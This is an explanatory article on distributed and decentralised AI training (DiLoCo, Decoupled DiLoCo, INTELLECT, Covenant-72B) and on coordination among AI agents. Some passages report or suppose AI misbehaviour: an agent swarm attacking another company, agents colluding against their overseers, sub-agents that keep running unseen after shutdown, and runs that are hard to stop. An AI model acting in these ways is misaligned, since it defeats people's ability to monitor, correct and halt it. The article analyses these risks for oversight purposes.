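# Coordination among AI systems through distributed training and inference: safety benefits and risks

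## What it means to spread a computation over many machines or many models

Large AI systems seldom run on a single machine. Developers train one model on tens of thousands of chips, sometimes in several data centres at once, and volunteers pool their own computers to train models too. Companies also divide one job among dozens or hundreds of running copies of a model. In each case, the machines or copies together do what none could do alone, but the people responsible find it harder to see everything the system is doing, to stop it, or to work out afterwards what caused a given result. The general public became aware of the issue after July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, as CBS News reported in *What is an "AI swarm"*.

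### Parameters, gradients, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, stacks of layers in which simple units pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a parameter or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how an image model's early layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects. These features are stored in the parameters rather than written by engineers, so anyone with a copy of the parameters has the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion parameters, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan's *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

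A new network starts with arbitrary parameters and produces nonsense. To improve it one needs a measure of how wrong its output is, the loss *L*, which for a language model is roughly how little probability it gave to the word that really came next. The gradient then tells, for every parameter separately, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The remedy is to move each parameter *w* a small step the other way:

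*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the gradient's entry for some parameter is 2 and *η* is 0.01, that parameter goes down by 0.02. For anyone who wants to spread the work out, the awkward fact is the gradient's length. It has one entry per parameter, which makes it about as bulky as the model itself.

In each training step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the software compares them with the true text, works back through the layers to find the gradient (the backward pass), and uses it to update the parameters. Training repeats this step a very large number of times over a very large body of data. The total amount of arithmetic is a rough guide to what a model can do, so some laws set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which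 legal duties begin.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Only the forward pass runs, the parameters don't change, and a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training can also include inference. Developers now teach models to reason by having them write out many attempts at a problem, scoring the attempts, and then adjusting the parameters. Kryś and colleagues estimate that this stage can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, compared with one in the earlier stage of training. Most of the work in such training is therefore inference, and a machine that helps with it can send back text and scores instead of gradients.

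### Why ordinary training keeps its chips together

One chip would need far too long to train a large model, so developers use data parallelism. Each of *N* workers (a worker being a machine, or group of machines, that does one share of the run) holds a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data. Each computes its own gradient. Then they exchange gradients, take the average,

*g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

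and every copy makes the same update. If the slices are equal in size, this average is the gradient that one giant machine would have found on all the data at once, so the copies never differ and the model is none the worse. The price is traffic. Something as large as the model has to travel after every step, which is to say every few seconds.

The delay depends on the connection between machines. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives speeds of over 500 gigabytes a second inside one server, over 200 gigabits a second between servers in one cluster, and only hundreds of megabits a second between distant sites (a byte is eight bits). A 200-gigabyte gradient would take about 0.4 seconds to cross a single link inside a server, 8 seconds to cross one between servers, and a little over an hour to cross a 400-megabit-a-second line between sites. Real systems shorten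 all of these times by running many links side by side, but the ten-thousandfold gap between the fastest and slowest links is hard to close.

Kryś and colleagues calculate how long chips sit idle while waiting for the exchange. If a step takes 4 seconds and the exchange takes 1, the chips are idle a fifth of the time. Over the public internet, they assume the exchange takes 60 seconds, so the chips work for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If the exchange happens only once every 500 steps, the chips work for 2,000 seconds in every 2,060, or over 97% of the time. The 60-second figure is optimistic, because half a minute each way on a 400-megabit line moves only 1.5 gigabytes, far less than a large model. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and crude ways of merging them damage the model badly. Researchers have had methods that largely avoid this damage only since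 about 2023.

Besides speed, ordinary training of the largest models requires identical chips to stay almost perfectly synchronised, as Douillard (2026) explains in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind post. This is hard to maintain across thousands of chips, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

### Three arrangements, and what travels between the parts

When one model trains at many sites, the workers share parameter changes. Each worker updates its own copy of the model, and the workers then combine their changes into one shared model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which a central synchroniser combines the changes instead. The messages are huge, but with newer methods they can be infrequent.

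When one model runs in pieces on many machines, each machine holds some of the layers, and possibly none holds the whole model. The machines send each other activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If a layer passes on 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, each token requires sending only 20 kilobytes from one machine to the next. But every token has to go through every machine in turn, so delay matters more than volume. Developers can also split a model this way for training, and Dong and colleagues explain that the machines then exchange both activations and gradients.

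When many agents work on one job, each can call on a whole model, and they mostly send one another text: instructions, reports, program code and notes in a shared folder. Any network connection can carry this text. It is also the only one of the three kinds of traffic that people can read, since gradients and activations are lists of numbers that reveal almost nothing about what the system is doing. This makes agents easier to supervise, though supervisors shouldn't rely on it too heavily. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes reviewers who approve everything because there is too much to check, and agents whose messages drift into a shorthand that people can no longer follow.

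### Distributed and decentralised training

The words "distributed" and "decentralised" cause trouble, because writers use both for almost anything with more than one computer in it. "Distributed training" once meant training on several chips. Every large model now needs many chips, so in that sense the phrase no longer picks anything out. Kryś and colleagues propose to divide the ground by who is in charge:

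- **Distributed training** runs across physically distant pools of computing power, and a central entity coordinates it.
- **Decentralised training** runs on computing power that a community contributes, without a central coordinating entity.

Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in more than one data centre, as an example of distributed training. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained over the internet. Grok 3 is neither, because xAI trained it alone and in one place. Companies distribute their training largely because of electricity. The biggest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households, and the projections they cite reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is difficult to find in any one location. Community projects decentralise training because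 they want powerful models that do not belong to the large companies.

Policy debate often confuses distributed training with decentralised training, and the terminology in the research literature adds to the confusion. Dong and colleagues call both "decentralized", using "organizational" for companies and governments with several clusters and "community-driven" for everyone else. A legislator who overlooked the adjective could easily write a rule for volunteers that also applied to Google, or a rule for Google that no volunteer could follow. The distinction matters because distributed training has one company that can be inspected or ordered to stop, while decentralised training may have nobody in that position.

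Kryś and colleagues grant, however, that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. A run can have contributors on several continents and still rely on one server to merge their work, or on one organisation to assign tasks and monitor the machines. Read strictly, "without a central coordinating entity" describes a goal that no protocol had met, and INTELLECT-1 does not qualify even though it is used to illustrate the definition. A more workable criterion is that training is decentralised when the machines belong to many independent owners. The amount of central control that remains can then be assessed for each run.

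### Agents, instances, sub-agents and swarms

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Reid and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the model plans, acts and observes the outcome, while the software around it turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as doing this with little or no human oversight, and lists delegating tasks to other agents among their usual actions, along with creating files and acting on the web.

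An instance is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model have the same parameters, but each has its own context (the text it has received and produced so far), so two instances can hold different information and do different things. But all instances share the model's flaws, so a thousand of them may make the same mistake at once. This is one form of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, data or surroundings. Reid and colleagues see nothing comparable in a human workforce, where people make different mistakes.

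A sub-agent takes its task from another agent, the orchestrator. In commercial coding tools, an orchestrator already splits up a programming job and starts several sub-agents in parallel. Among the failures Reid and colleagues list is one that follows from this design, in which an operator shuts down the orchestrator but the sub-agents it started keep running where the operator can't see them.

A swarm is a large group of agents that share information and divide work, with or without a leader. CBS News compares it to a bee colony, which divides up tasks without orders from the queen. Swarms can be benign, and the same article describes a hypothetical hospital whose agents fetch patient records and coordinate admissions. Such systems were still uncommon in business in mid-2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, with coding as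 the main exception. These firms were only a small sample of industry, however, and agents can also connect by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

### Coordination and collusion

Agents or machines coordinate when they fit their actions together, whether or not anyone approved it. Collusion is coordination that serves the participants' aims against the wishes or interests of the public or the people they work for.

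Two students who compare methods on the same coursework and hand in similar answers have done the task if the lecturer set a group report. If the lecturer wanted individual reports, the same conduct is misconduct on a par with plagiarism under the University of Aberdeen's *Collusion* rules. The University of Waterloo (2019), in its framework on the same offence, draws the line at cooperation "beyond what the instructor has indicated is acceptable" and adds that collaboration is otherwise good for learning.

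The same is true of agents. When twenty agents write a program together in a shared folder, the notes they leave there let them cooperate, which is the reason for using twenty. The same notes would invalidate a test of what each agent can do alone. To tell the two cases apart, one needs to know what the people in charge had permitted as well as what messages the agents sent.

The people in charge often fail to say which kinds of coordination they permit. Reid and colleagues count as collusion only behaviour that the agreed rules prohibit, which is a clear test but misses anything nobody thought to forbid. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is wider. It covers whatever subverts the designer's "intended objectives", so applying it requires some guesswork about what the designer intended. It also requires secrecy, which seems too strict, because agents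 might coordinate openly on a message board that nobody happens to read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) has the loosest definition, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and accepts that for simpler systems it may make no sense to speak of an intention to collude.

Permission can also come from people who benefit at the public's expense. Firms may welcome pricing software that coordinates to keep prices high, but their customers pay those prices. The definition of collusion therefore has to mention the public.

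### Four questions for any such system

Judging what joint action made possible requires a fair comparison. A hundred agents will usually get more done than one, but they also use roughly a hundred times the computing power, so the better test is whether they outperform a single agent given the same total computing power. Likewise, a company that trains at four sites gains only what it could not have had at one.

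Spreading a computation out can make it harder for anyone to see the whole. Training in a single place is fairly easy to detect, because a very large data centre is conspicuous and few companies have one. If the run is spread over many sites, each host may see only its own share. With agents, the reasoning is scattered across many contexts and hand-offs, and by default no single record holds all of it. Even complete records may not explain a harm afterwards. Reid and colleagues describe harms that arise from many individually reasonable actions, where an investigator with every log would still find no decisive step. Oversight in the full sense is people's ability to see what a system does, to stop it, and to trace an outcome to its cause.

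Somebody may be able to watch a distributed system without being able to stop it, or be able to stop it without knowing there is a reason to. Kryś and colleagues point out that in the peer-to-peer networks some decentralised projects aim for, losing a machine does not halt the run, because the others reorganise and carry on. This makes the run resilient, but it also means there is no off-switch. For agents, the ability to shut them down depends on whose they are. An organisation can shut down its own agents, but where agents of several organisations meet, it needs the others' agreement or a common set of rules. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues find that no party has the standing to enforce a shutdown.

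Many distributed designs rely on their parts to check one another. In peer-to-peer training, a new machine can join without anyone's approval because other machines verify its work through cryptographic proofs. Among agents, one model may review another's output, and according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, several of the more promising proposals for making AI safe rely on the systems involved not cooperating. Collusion would defeat such a check, but the check can also fail without it. If the reviewer and the author are instances of the same model, both may overlook the same error. In either case, an outsider sees only that the reviewer raised no objection. Messages between the systems may reveal collusion, but the absence of messages proves little, since systems with a common origin can make matching choices without communicating.

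## One company training a model across distant data centres: Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is the simplest form of distributed training, in which a single owner trains one model across several data centres. No outsider takes part and the machines have no interests of their own, so any loss of oversight comes only from distance and engineering. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research presented the system in April 2026. It builds on a 2023 algorithm called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training).

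### The original algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to train one language model on several groups of chips with poor connections between them. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Every worker receives the same shared parameters.
2. Each worker trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own portion of the data, without contacting the others. In the main experiment *H* was 500.
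3. Each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point and sends off the difference.
4. The workers average these differences and apply the average, with momentum, to the shared parameters. The next round starts from the result.

The average is

Δ = [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₙ)] / *N*

where *θ* is the full list of shared parameters at the start of the round, *θ*₁ to *θ*ₙ are the workers' lists at the end of it, and *N* is the number of workers. Each bracket is old minus new, so subtracting Δ from *θ* moves the shared model the way the workers went. Subtracting it once, and doing nothing else, would give the plain average of the workers' models. Researchers had trained models on mobile phones that way since 2017, but for language models it performed poorly. Douillard and colleagues therefore added momentum:

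*v* (new) = *μ* × *v* (old) + Δ

*θ* (new) = *θ* − *η* × (Δ + *μ* × *v* (new))

Here *v* is a running total of past moves, *μ* is the fraction of that total kept each round (0.9 in the paper's experiments), and *η* is a learning rate used only for the merge (0.7).

Suppose one parameter starts at 5.0 and two workers finish with 4.0 and 4.4. The differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so Δ is 0.8, and plain averaging would put the parameter at 4.2. In the first round *v* is also 0.8, and the rule subtracts 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.72), or about 1.06. This takes the parameter to 3.94, which is by design further than either worker moved it. If the workers move it by the same amount in the next round, the step grows to about 1.52, but if they reverse direction, the old momentum cancels part of the new move.

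The main test used a small model of 150 million parameters and eight workers. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Conventional training, with the same data and computing power but an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. A third run used the same computing power to make eight times as many updates, one after another. It reached 14.72, the best of the three, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo thus saves time and traffic, but the model learns somewhat less from its data than in the third run. The largest model they tried had 400 million parameters, which they noted was about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of 2023.

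In a side experiment, they discarded half of the workers' messages at random, and perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication. This matters for what came later because it showed that merging evidently didn't need every worker every time.

### What an exchange costs

Take a model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each. Its gradient fills 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds to cross a line that carries one gigabit a second. If the computing for one step takes 4 seconds, 500 steps work out like this:

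| | Exchange at every step | One exchange in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent by each worker | 10,000 GB | 20 GB |
| Time spent sending | 80,000 s (22 hours) | 160 s |
| Time spent computing | 2,000 s | 2,000 s |
| Share of time spent computing | 2.4% | 92.6% |
| Time for a run of 100,000 steps | 190 days | 5 days |

The calculation is slightly optimistic for both columns because it assumes each site sends the model only once. When *N* sites exchange data in a ring, each must send 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the model. With eight sites, that is 1.75 times the model's size, so the exchange takes 280 seconds and the share in the last column falls to 88%.

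Even when exchanges are rare, each one sends a lot of data at once, and all the workers sit idle until it finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in three ways. The method splits the model into fragments and sends one at a time, lets the workers keep computing while a fragment is in transit, and rounds the numbers sent to four bits each. Splitting the 20 gigabytes into 24 equal fragments makes each one 0.83 gigabytes, and four-bit rounding reduces that to 0.21, which takes under two seconds to send over the line. In the paper's simulation of a ten-billion-parameter model, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required about 200 gigabits a second with conventional training and between 1 and 5 with Streaming DiLoCo. A larger model can even use a slower line, because its computing time per step grows faster than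 the amount of data it sends.

The second idea, computing during the transfer, helps little on slow lines. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of it alone at 100 and 200 megabits a second. The share of time spent computing stayed at 36% on the slower line and rose from 53% to 54% on the faster one. A worker can't run ahead for more than about five steps without harming the model, and on such lines the data takes much longer than five steps to arrive. Lines between a company's data centres are usually much faster.

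### What Decoupled DiLoCo changes

In all of this, the workers are still synchronized, so a breakdown at one site delays the rest, as in ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* presents the problem as a choice between keeping identical copies of the model everywhere and keeping the run going. Conventional training prioritizes identical copies and stops when a part fails, so Google's team gave up identical copies to let the run continue.

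In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central synchroniser holds the official parameters. It runs on ordinary processors, which break down less often than large arrays of AI chips. The workers (the paper calls them learners) are asynchronous, meaning they never wait for the synchroniser or each other. After every step, a worker reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. When a newly merged fragment arrives, the worker overwrites its own copy and continues training.

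The synchroniser doesn't wait for everyone either. It starts a merge once a minimum number of workers, the quorum *K*, have reported. In most of the experiments *K* was 1. Taken alone, that rule would often produce a merge of one worker with nobody, so the team added a grace period for late reports. An exchange may take up to two steps' worth of time, and

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

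If a step takes one second, the quorum arrives after 0.3 seconds, and merging and sending take 0.9 seconds, then 0.8 seconds are left. The synchroniser uses part of this time to include workers that finish late. The workers keep computing during the wait, so it doesn't slow them down.

Workers on fast chips get through more text between merges than workers on slow ones, and the merge allows for that. Each worker that reported in time gets a weight *q*, and the plain average becomes a weighted one:

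*q*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ × (*T*ᵢ / *S*ᵢ)

Δ = [*q*₁(*θ* − *θ*₁) + *q*₂(*θ* − *θ*₂) + …] / (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + …)

*T* is the number of tokens the worker has processed since it last received this fragment, *S* is the number of steps it took to process them, and *θ* now stands for a single fragment. A worker that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets twice the weight of one that processed 12 million in 12, so its move counts for two thirds of the result. The second factor gives more weight to workers that process more text in each step, because a gradient computed from more text is more reliable. A missing worker gets a weight of zero.

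The team found that the workers' moves were nearly at right angles to one another. The average of eight such moves of equal length is only about 35% as long as each move (one divided by the square root of eight), so the merged model would progress slowly. For most of the model, they therefore average the directions and lengths separately, then give the average direction the average length. With 16 workers, this raised the mean score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. They kept the plain weighted average for the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

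A worker that stalls briefly resumes with slightly old parameters, which the normal cycle refreshes fragment by fragment over the next 24 steps. After a long absence, a worker instead copies the current state from a healthy one while the rest of the run continues. New workers can join the same way.

### The tests, simulated and real

Some of Google's figures come from pure simulation, some from real training with artificial breakdowns, and one from a real run across the United States. For most of these tests, the team trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 models, usually with eight workers.

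| Test | Baseline | Decoupled DiLoCo | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centres | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulation |
| Useful computing time with 1.2 million chips | 27%, or 58% if the run can shrink around a fault | 88% | Simulation |
| Average score on text tests after such failures | 69.7 | 69.8 | Real training, artificial failures |
| Average score on image tests after such failures | 59.4 | 58.6 | Real training, artificial failures |
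| Useful computing time on two generations of chip | 84% when each merge waits for all eight workers | 100% | Real chips, some added speed differences |
| Step time with workers in four US regions | At least 10 to 20 times longer | About the same as in one data centre | Real run |

The bandwidth figures assume a five-billion-parameter model, steps of one second, and chips that compute 95% of the time. The 236-fold saving can be split into three factors. Each fragment is sent once every 24 steps, which reduces traffic by a factor of 24. This interval is *H*, which was 500 in the 2023 algorithm. Four-bit rounding gives another factor of 4, and without it the system needs 3.3 gigabits a second. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from sending data while the chips compute. The team could have cut the traffic further, but they write that saving bandwidth was not their main goal.

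Google is rich enough to buy bandwidth. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate by Sevilla and Troynikov that 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, could work as a single ten-gigawatt machine. But more fibre doesn't stop chips from breaking, so the failure tests matter more.

In those tests the team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so with 1.2 million chips one fails every 26 seconds. They drew the failures at random, took the broken chip's whole group of neighbours out of service, and returned the group after a random delay. They reported goodput, the percentage of available computing time spent on useful steps. Conventional training spends much of its time stopped, whereas with eight workers a fault stops only an eighth of the machines.

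The widely quoted comparison of 88% with 27% exaggerates the new system's advantage, because the 27% is for training that can't adapt to a fault at all. Google had already trained its Gemini 2.5 models with a method that drops the broken part, pauses to reorganise and continues with fewer chips. That method gets 58% in the simulation. Douillard uses the 27% figure in the announcement, but the paper's conclusion uses the 58%. The gap also depends on the number of chips, and at 150,000 simulated chips it is ten percentage points, 98% against 88%. That is nearer to what a company would gain now, since clusters typically hold upwards of 100,000 accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*. The team also describe the failure rate in their simulation as aggressive.

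To measure how failures affect the model, the team trained real models on thousands of chips and removed data from each step in proportion to the simulated failures. A five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens matched its conventional counterpart, as the table shows. Without failures, and with much less training data, the Decoupled version scored slightly lower than the conventional one on image tests, with 47.2 against 49.3 at five billion parameters and 55.3 against 56.2 at nine billion. With two billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, the Decoupled version scored higher, 52.1 against 50.6. These differences probably mean little, since image scores ranged from 35.5 to 37.6 across three interchangeable ways of dividing a model into fragments. After a further round of training, the model trained with simulated failures scored three points lower than the conventional one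 on a knowledge test and five points higher on school mathematics.

In a trial with mixed hardware, the grace period recovered almost all the model quality lost by not waiting for slower workers. Four workers ran on one generation of Google's TPU chips and four on another. The slowest trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team varied the speeds by another 10%. When every merge waited for all eight workers, the chips did useful work 84% of the time and the model averaged 37.6 on image tests. With a quorum of one and no grace period, the chips never idled, but the score dropped to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised it to 37.0 and still kept the chips fully busy.

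Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that are available only some of the time. In another experiment, the team started with four workers and at times raised the number to sixteen, to imitate data centres with chips free at night. The run finished in 62% of the normal time, with no clear loss of quality. Conventional training with the same extra chips took 80%, because it had to stop and reorganise whenever chips were added or removed.

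The one long-distance run trained a twelve-billion-parameter model with workers in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, over lines of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This is the best evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but the evidence for its speed is weaker. Douillard's announcement says the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious project would have reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run.

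All of these models are small. Training five billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations (six for each parameter and token), and Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 2,200 times as many. There is some reason to expect the method to work on larger models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) used results from smaller models to predict that DiLoCo would beat conventional training on larger ones in many settings. Its larger runs confirmed this, with less than a hundredth of the communication. But it tested the older version, in which every worker takes part in every merge. Nobody has published a test of the asynchronous version at close to the size of a leading model.

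### Losing a site and stopping a run

The design clearly improves reliability. If a power cut or network fault hits one data centre, the run temporarily loses that site's share of the work, and the site can rejoin after repair without a restart. The simulations account for how often chips break, how fast they work and how long repairs take, but not for a breakdown of the synchroniser or a programming error that every worker shares. Dividing the machines into eight groups protects against faults that strike one group at a time, but not against a correlated failure, such as a fault common to all eight.

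The same property makes the run harder to stop from any one place. With a quorum of one, it continues, though slowly, as long as a single worker is left. A local authority, a power company or the staff of one data centre could halt a training run housed in a single building by shutting that building, but they would only slow this one down. Rahman notes that Kryś and colleagues list "decreased shutdownability" of misaligned or misused models among the risks of distributed and decentralised training. In Google's case the change is one of degree, because the older method that shrinks around a fault could also resume after a pause without some of its machines.

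Google can still stop the run easily, because its Pathways system allocates the chips to every worker and to the synchroniser, and the company can withdraw them all. Switching off only the synchroniser would end the merging, but, if the published algorithm is read literally, the workers would go on training separately and drift apart. They never wait for the synchroniser, and they rely on it to learn how far the whole run has got. Every worker also holds a complete copy of the model, so an operator who wants to delete the model has to delete it at each site as well as from the saved backups. Each site is also another place from which a thief could take it.

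Google can also see the whole run, perhaps better than in many conventional ones. The synchroniser receives updates from each working machine group at every step, and it holds the official version of the model, the natural one to test for dangerous abilities. During the run, the system also keeps an event tape that records which workers joined each merge, how many tokens each had processed, and when each failed or came back. Engineers can replay the tape to reproduce the training bit for bit. If a model had a strange fault, they could in principle trace when it appeared and which worker's data came in just before. A full replay would take about as much computing as the original run, so this is a tool for serious cases. It also doesn't help an outside inspector who visits a single site, which is a problem for laws that depend on finding large training runs.

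The workers don't check one another. The synchroniser weights each worker's contribution by the number of tokens and steps that worker reports, and the published merging method doesn't test whether the contribution improves the model. If a group of chips silently produced wrong numbers, the synchroniser would therefore merge those errors with the other workers' contributions. Google can accept this because, unlike a project that runs on strangers' computers, it owns the machines, chooses their data and can inspect any that malfunction.

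## Training a model on machines with many owners: Covenant-72B and the INTELLECT runs

Projects that train on other people's machines do not have that control over them. They must attract contributors, cope when some leave without warning, and keep bad work out of the merge. Most public knowledge of how to do this with large language models comes from three runs. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, and Covenant AI organised the largest, Covenant-72B. The figures below come from the organisers' reports, except the number of machines in INTELLECT-2, which comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

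| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | December 2024 | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
| Training | From scratch, 1 trillion tokens | Further training of a finished model, on a pool of 285,000 problems | From scratch, 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Contributors | 30 in all, at most 14 servers at once | Over 800 machines | At least 70 in all, about 17 in each merge |
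| Hardware | Servers with 8 H100 chips | Mixed | Servers with 8 or more B200 chips |
| Entry | By approval | Open | Open |
| Payment | None, sponsors donated computing time | Rewards for accepted work, penalties for rejected work | Cryptocurrency, according to a score |

### How the runs worked

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, set the interval between merges at 100 steps, which took a server about 38 minutes. When all the servers were in the United States, the exchange that followed took a median of 103 seconds, and the chips were computing 96% of the time. When the servers spanned three continents, it took nearly eight minutes, and the chips were computing 83% of the time. The run lasted 42 days and used at most 112 chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 of the same kind for Llama 3, according to Dong and colleagues.

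A new server copied the current model from one already in the run while the others paused, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any that stayed silent for six seconds. The run handled servers leaving one at a time well, but when 4 of 12 disappeared together, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy.

The finished model was about as good as a conventionally trained model from early 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, it scored 37.5%, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), which were trained on the same number of tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, it scored 72.3%, below even LLaMA-7B's 78.2%. Epoch AI rates it level with a small Qwen model released at about the same time and trained with a similar amount of computing, so training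 it in a decentralised way probably did little to reduce its performance.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) divided the work differently. It started from QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason, and trained it further by having it attempt problems in mathematics and programming. Strangers' machines generated the attempts, and Prime Intellect's own cluster used them to adjust the parameters. The strangers' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the central cluster. For each round of training they supplied 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems, and software marked each one right or wrong. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of new parameters took 14 minutes on average, so the strangers' machines worked with a version at least two rounds old. In earlier tests on a small model, delays of up to four rounds had done no harm.

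Contributors joined by installing software that checked their machine, registered it in a shared ledger and waited for an invitation from a central server. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trained model improved on QwQ-32B, although the run ended before the model had learned to keep its answers to a requested length. This comparison is less informative than INTELLECT-1's because most of the model's ability came from its earlier, central training. Prime Intellect went back to training entirely on a central cluster for INTELLECT-3.

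*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in opening a run to strangers. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency for AI work and has many subnets, each with its own task. Anyone could register on Subnet 3 without approval, download an assigned portion of text, train the model on it and upload the changes to online storage for the other participants to fetch. But a server with eight B200 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, so few private individuals could have taken part.

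The pay came largely from newly issued tokens. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, Bittensor halved its daily issue to 3,600 tokens in December 2025, and a subnet gets a share only while more money flows into it than out. Contributors' income therefore depended on investors as well as on the quality of their work.

Each worker trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It added most of what it had left out to its next message. With 12 more bits to mark each change's position, a message comes to about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes for the full list at 32 bits a number. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average and that chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They also assume that each participant's connection ran at no more than 110 megabits a second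 for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 143 seconds and downloading 19 other files about ten minutes, so either the connections were faster or the limit applied to each chip separately.

Before any chat training, Covenant-72B roughly matched two conventional models of similar size on standard tests. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, and 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6, against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues attribute their model's lower scores to differences in data and training recipe, but those differences could also explain its higher scores, since its training text was newer than LLaMA-2's. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B is again a few years behind the best models.

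### Growth, and the distance to the frontier

Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the leading companies. The largest decentralised runs still used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. If both growth rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

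Slow connections are the lesser problem. Conventional training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over a 60-megabit home line. But Epoch AI expects that rarer merges, rounding and sparser messages, used together, can handle far larger models than anyone has yet trained this way. These methods reduce quality somewhat. Going from one worker to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and if that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times as much computing as a central one.

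Gathering enough computers is harder. At the end of 2025 the largest active network, which was training Covenant-72B, performed 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a three-hundredth of what one leading data centre could do. Epoch AI looked at two precedents for how large such a network could become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and 100 days at that rate would give 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's machines cost around $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. On this evidence, networks might grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

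By 2026, the compute used in decentralized training runs had fallen behind its earlier growth rate of 20 times a year. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (six per parameter per token), within Epoch AI's range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ for the largest such runs of 2025. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared fifteen months earlier, while the earlier rate would have meant a factor of about 42. Eightfold growth in fifteen months is a little over fivefold a year, about the same pace as for frontier models, though two runs give only a rough measure.

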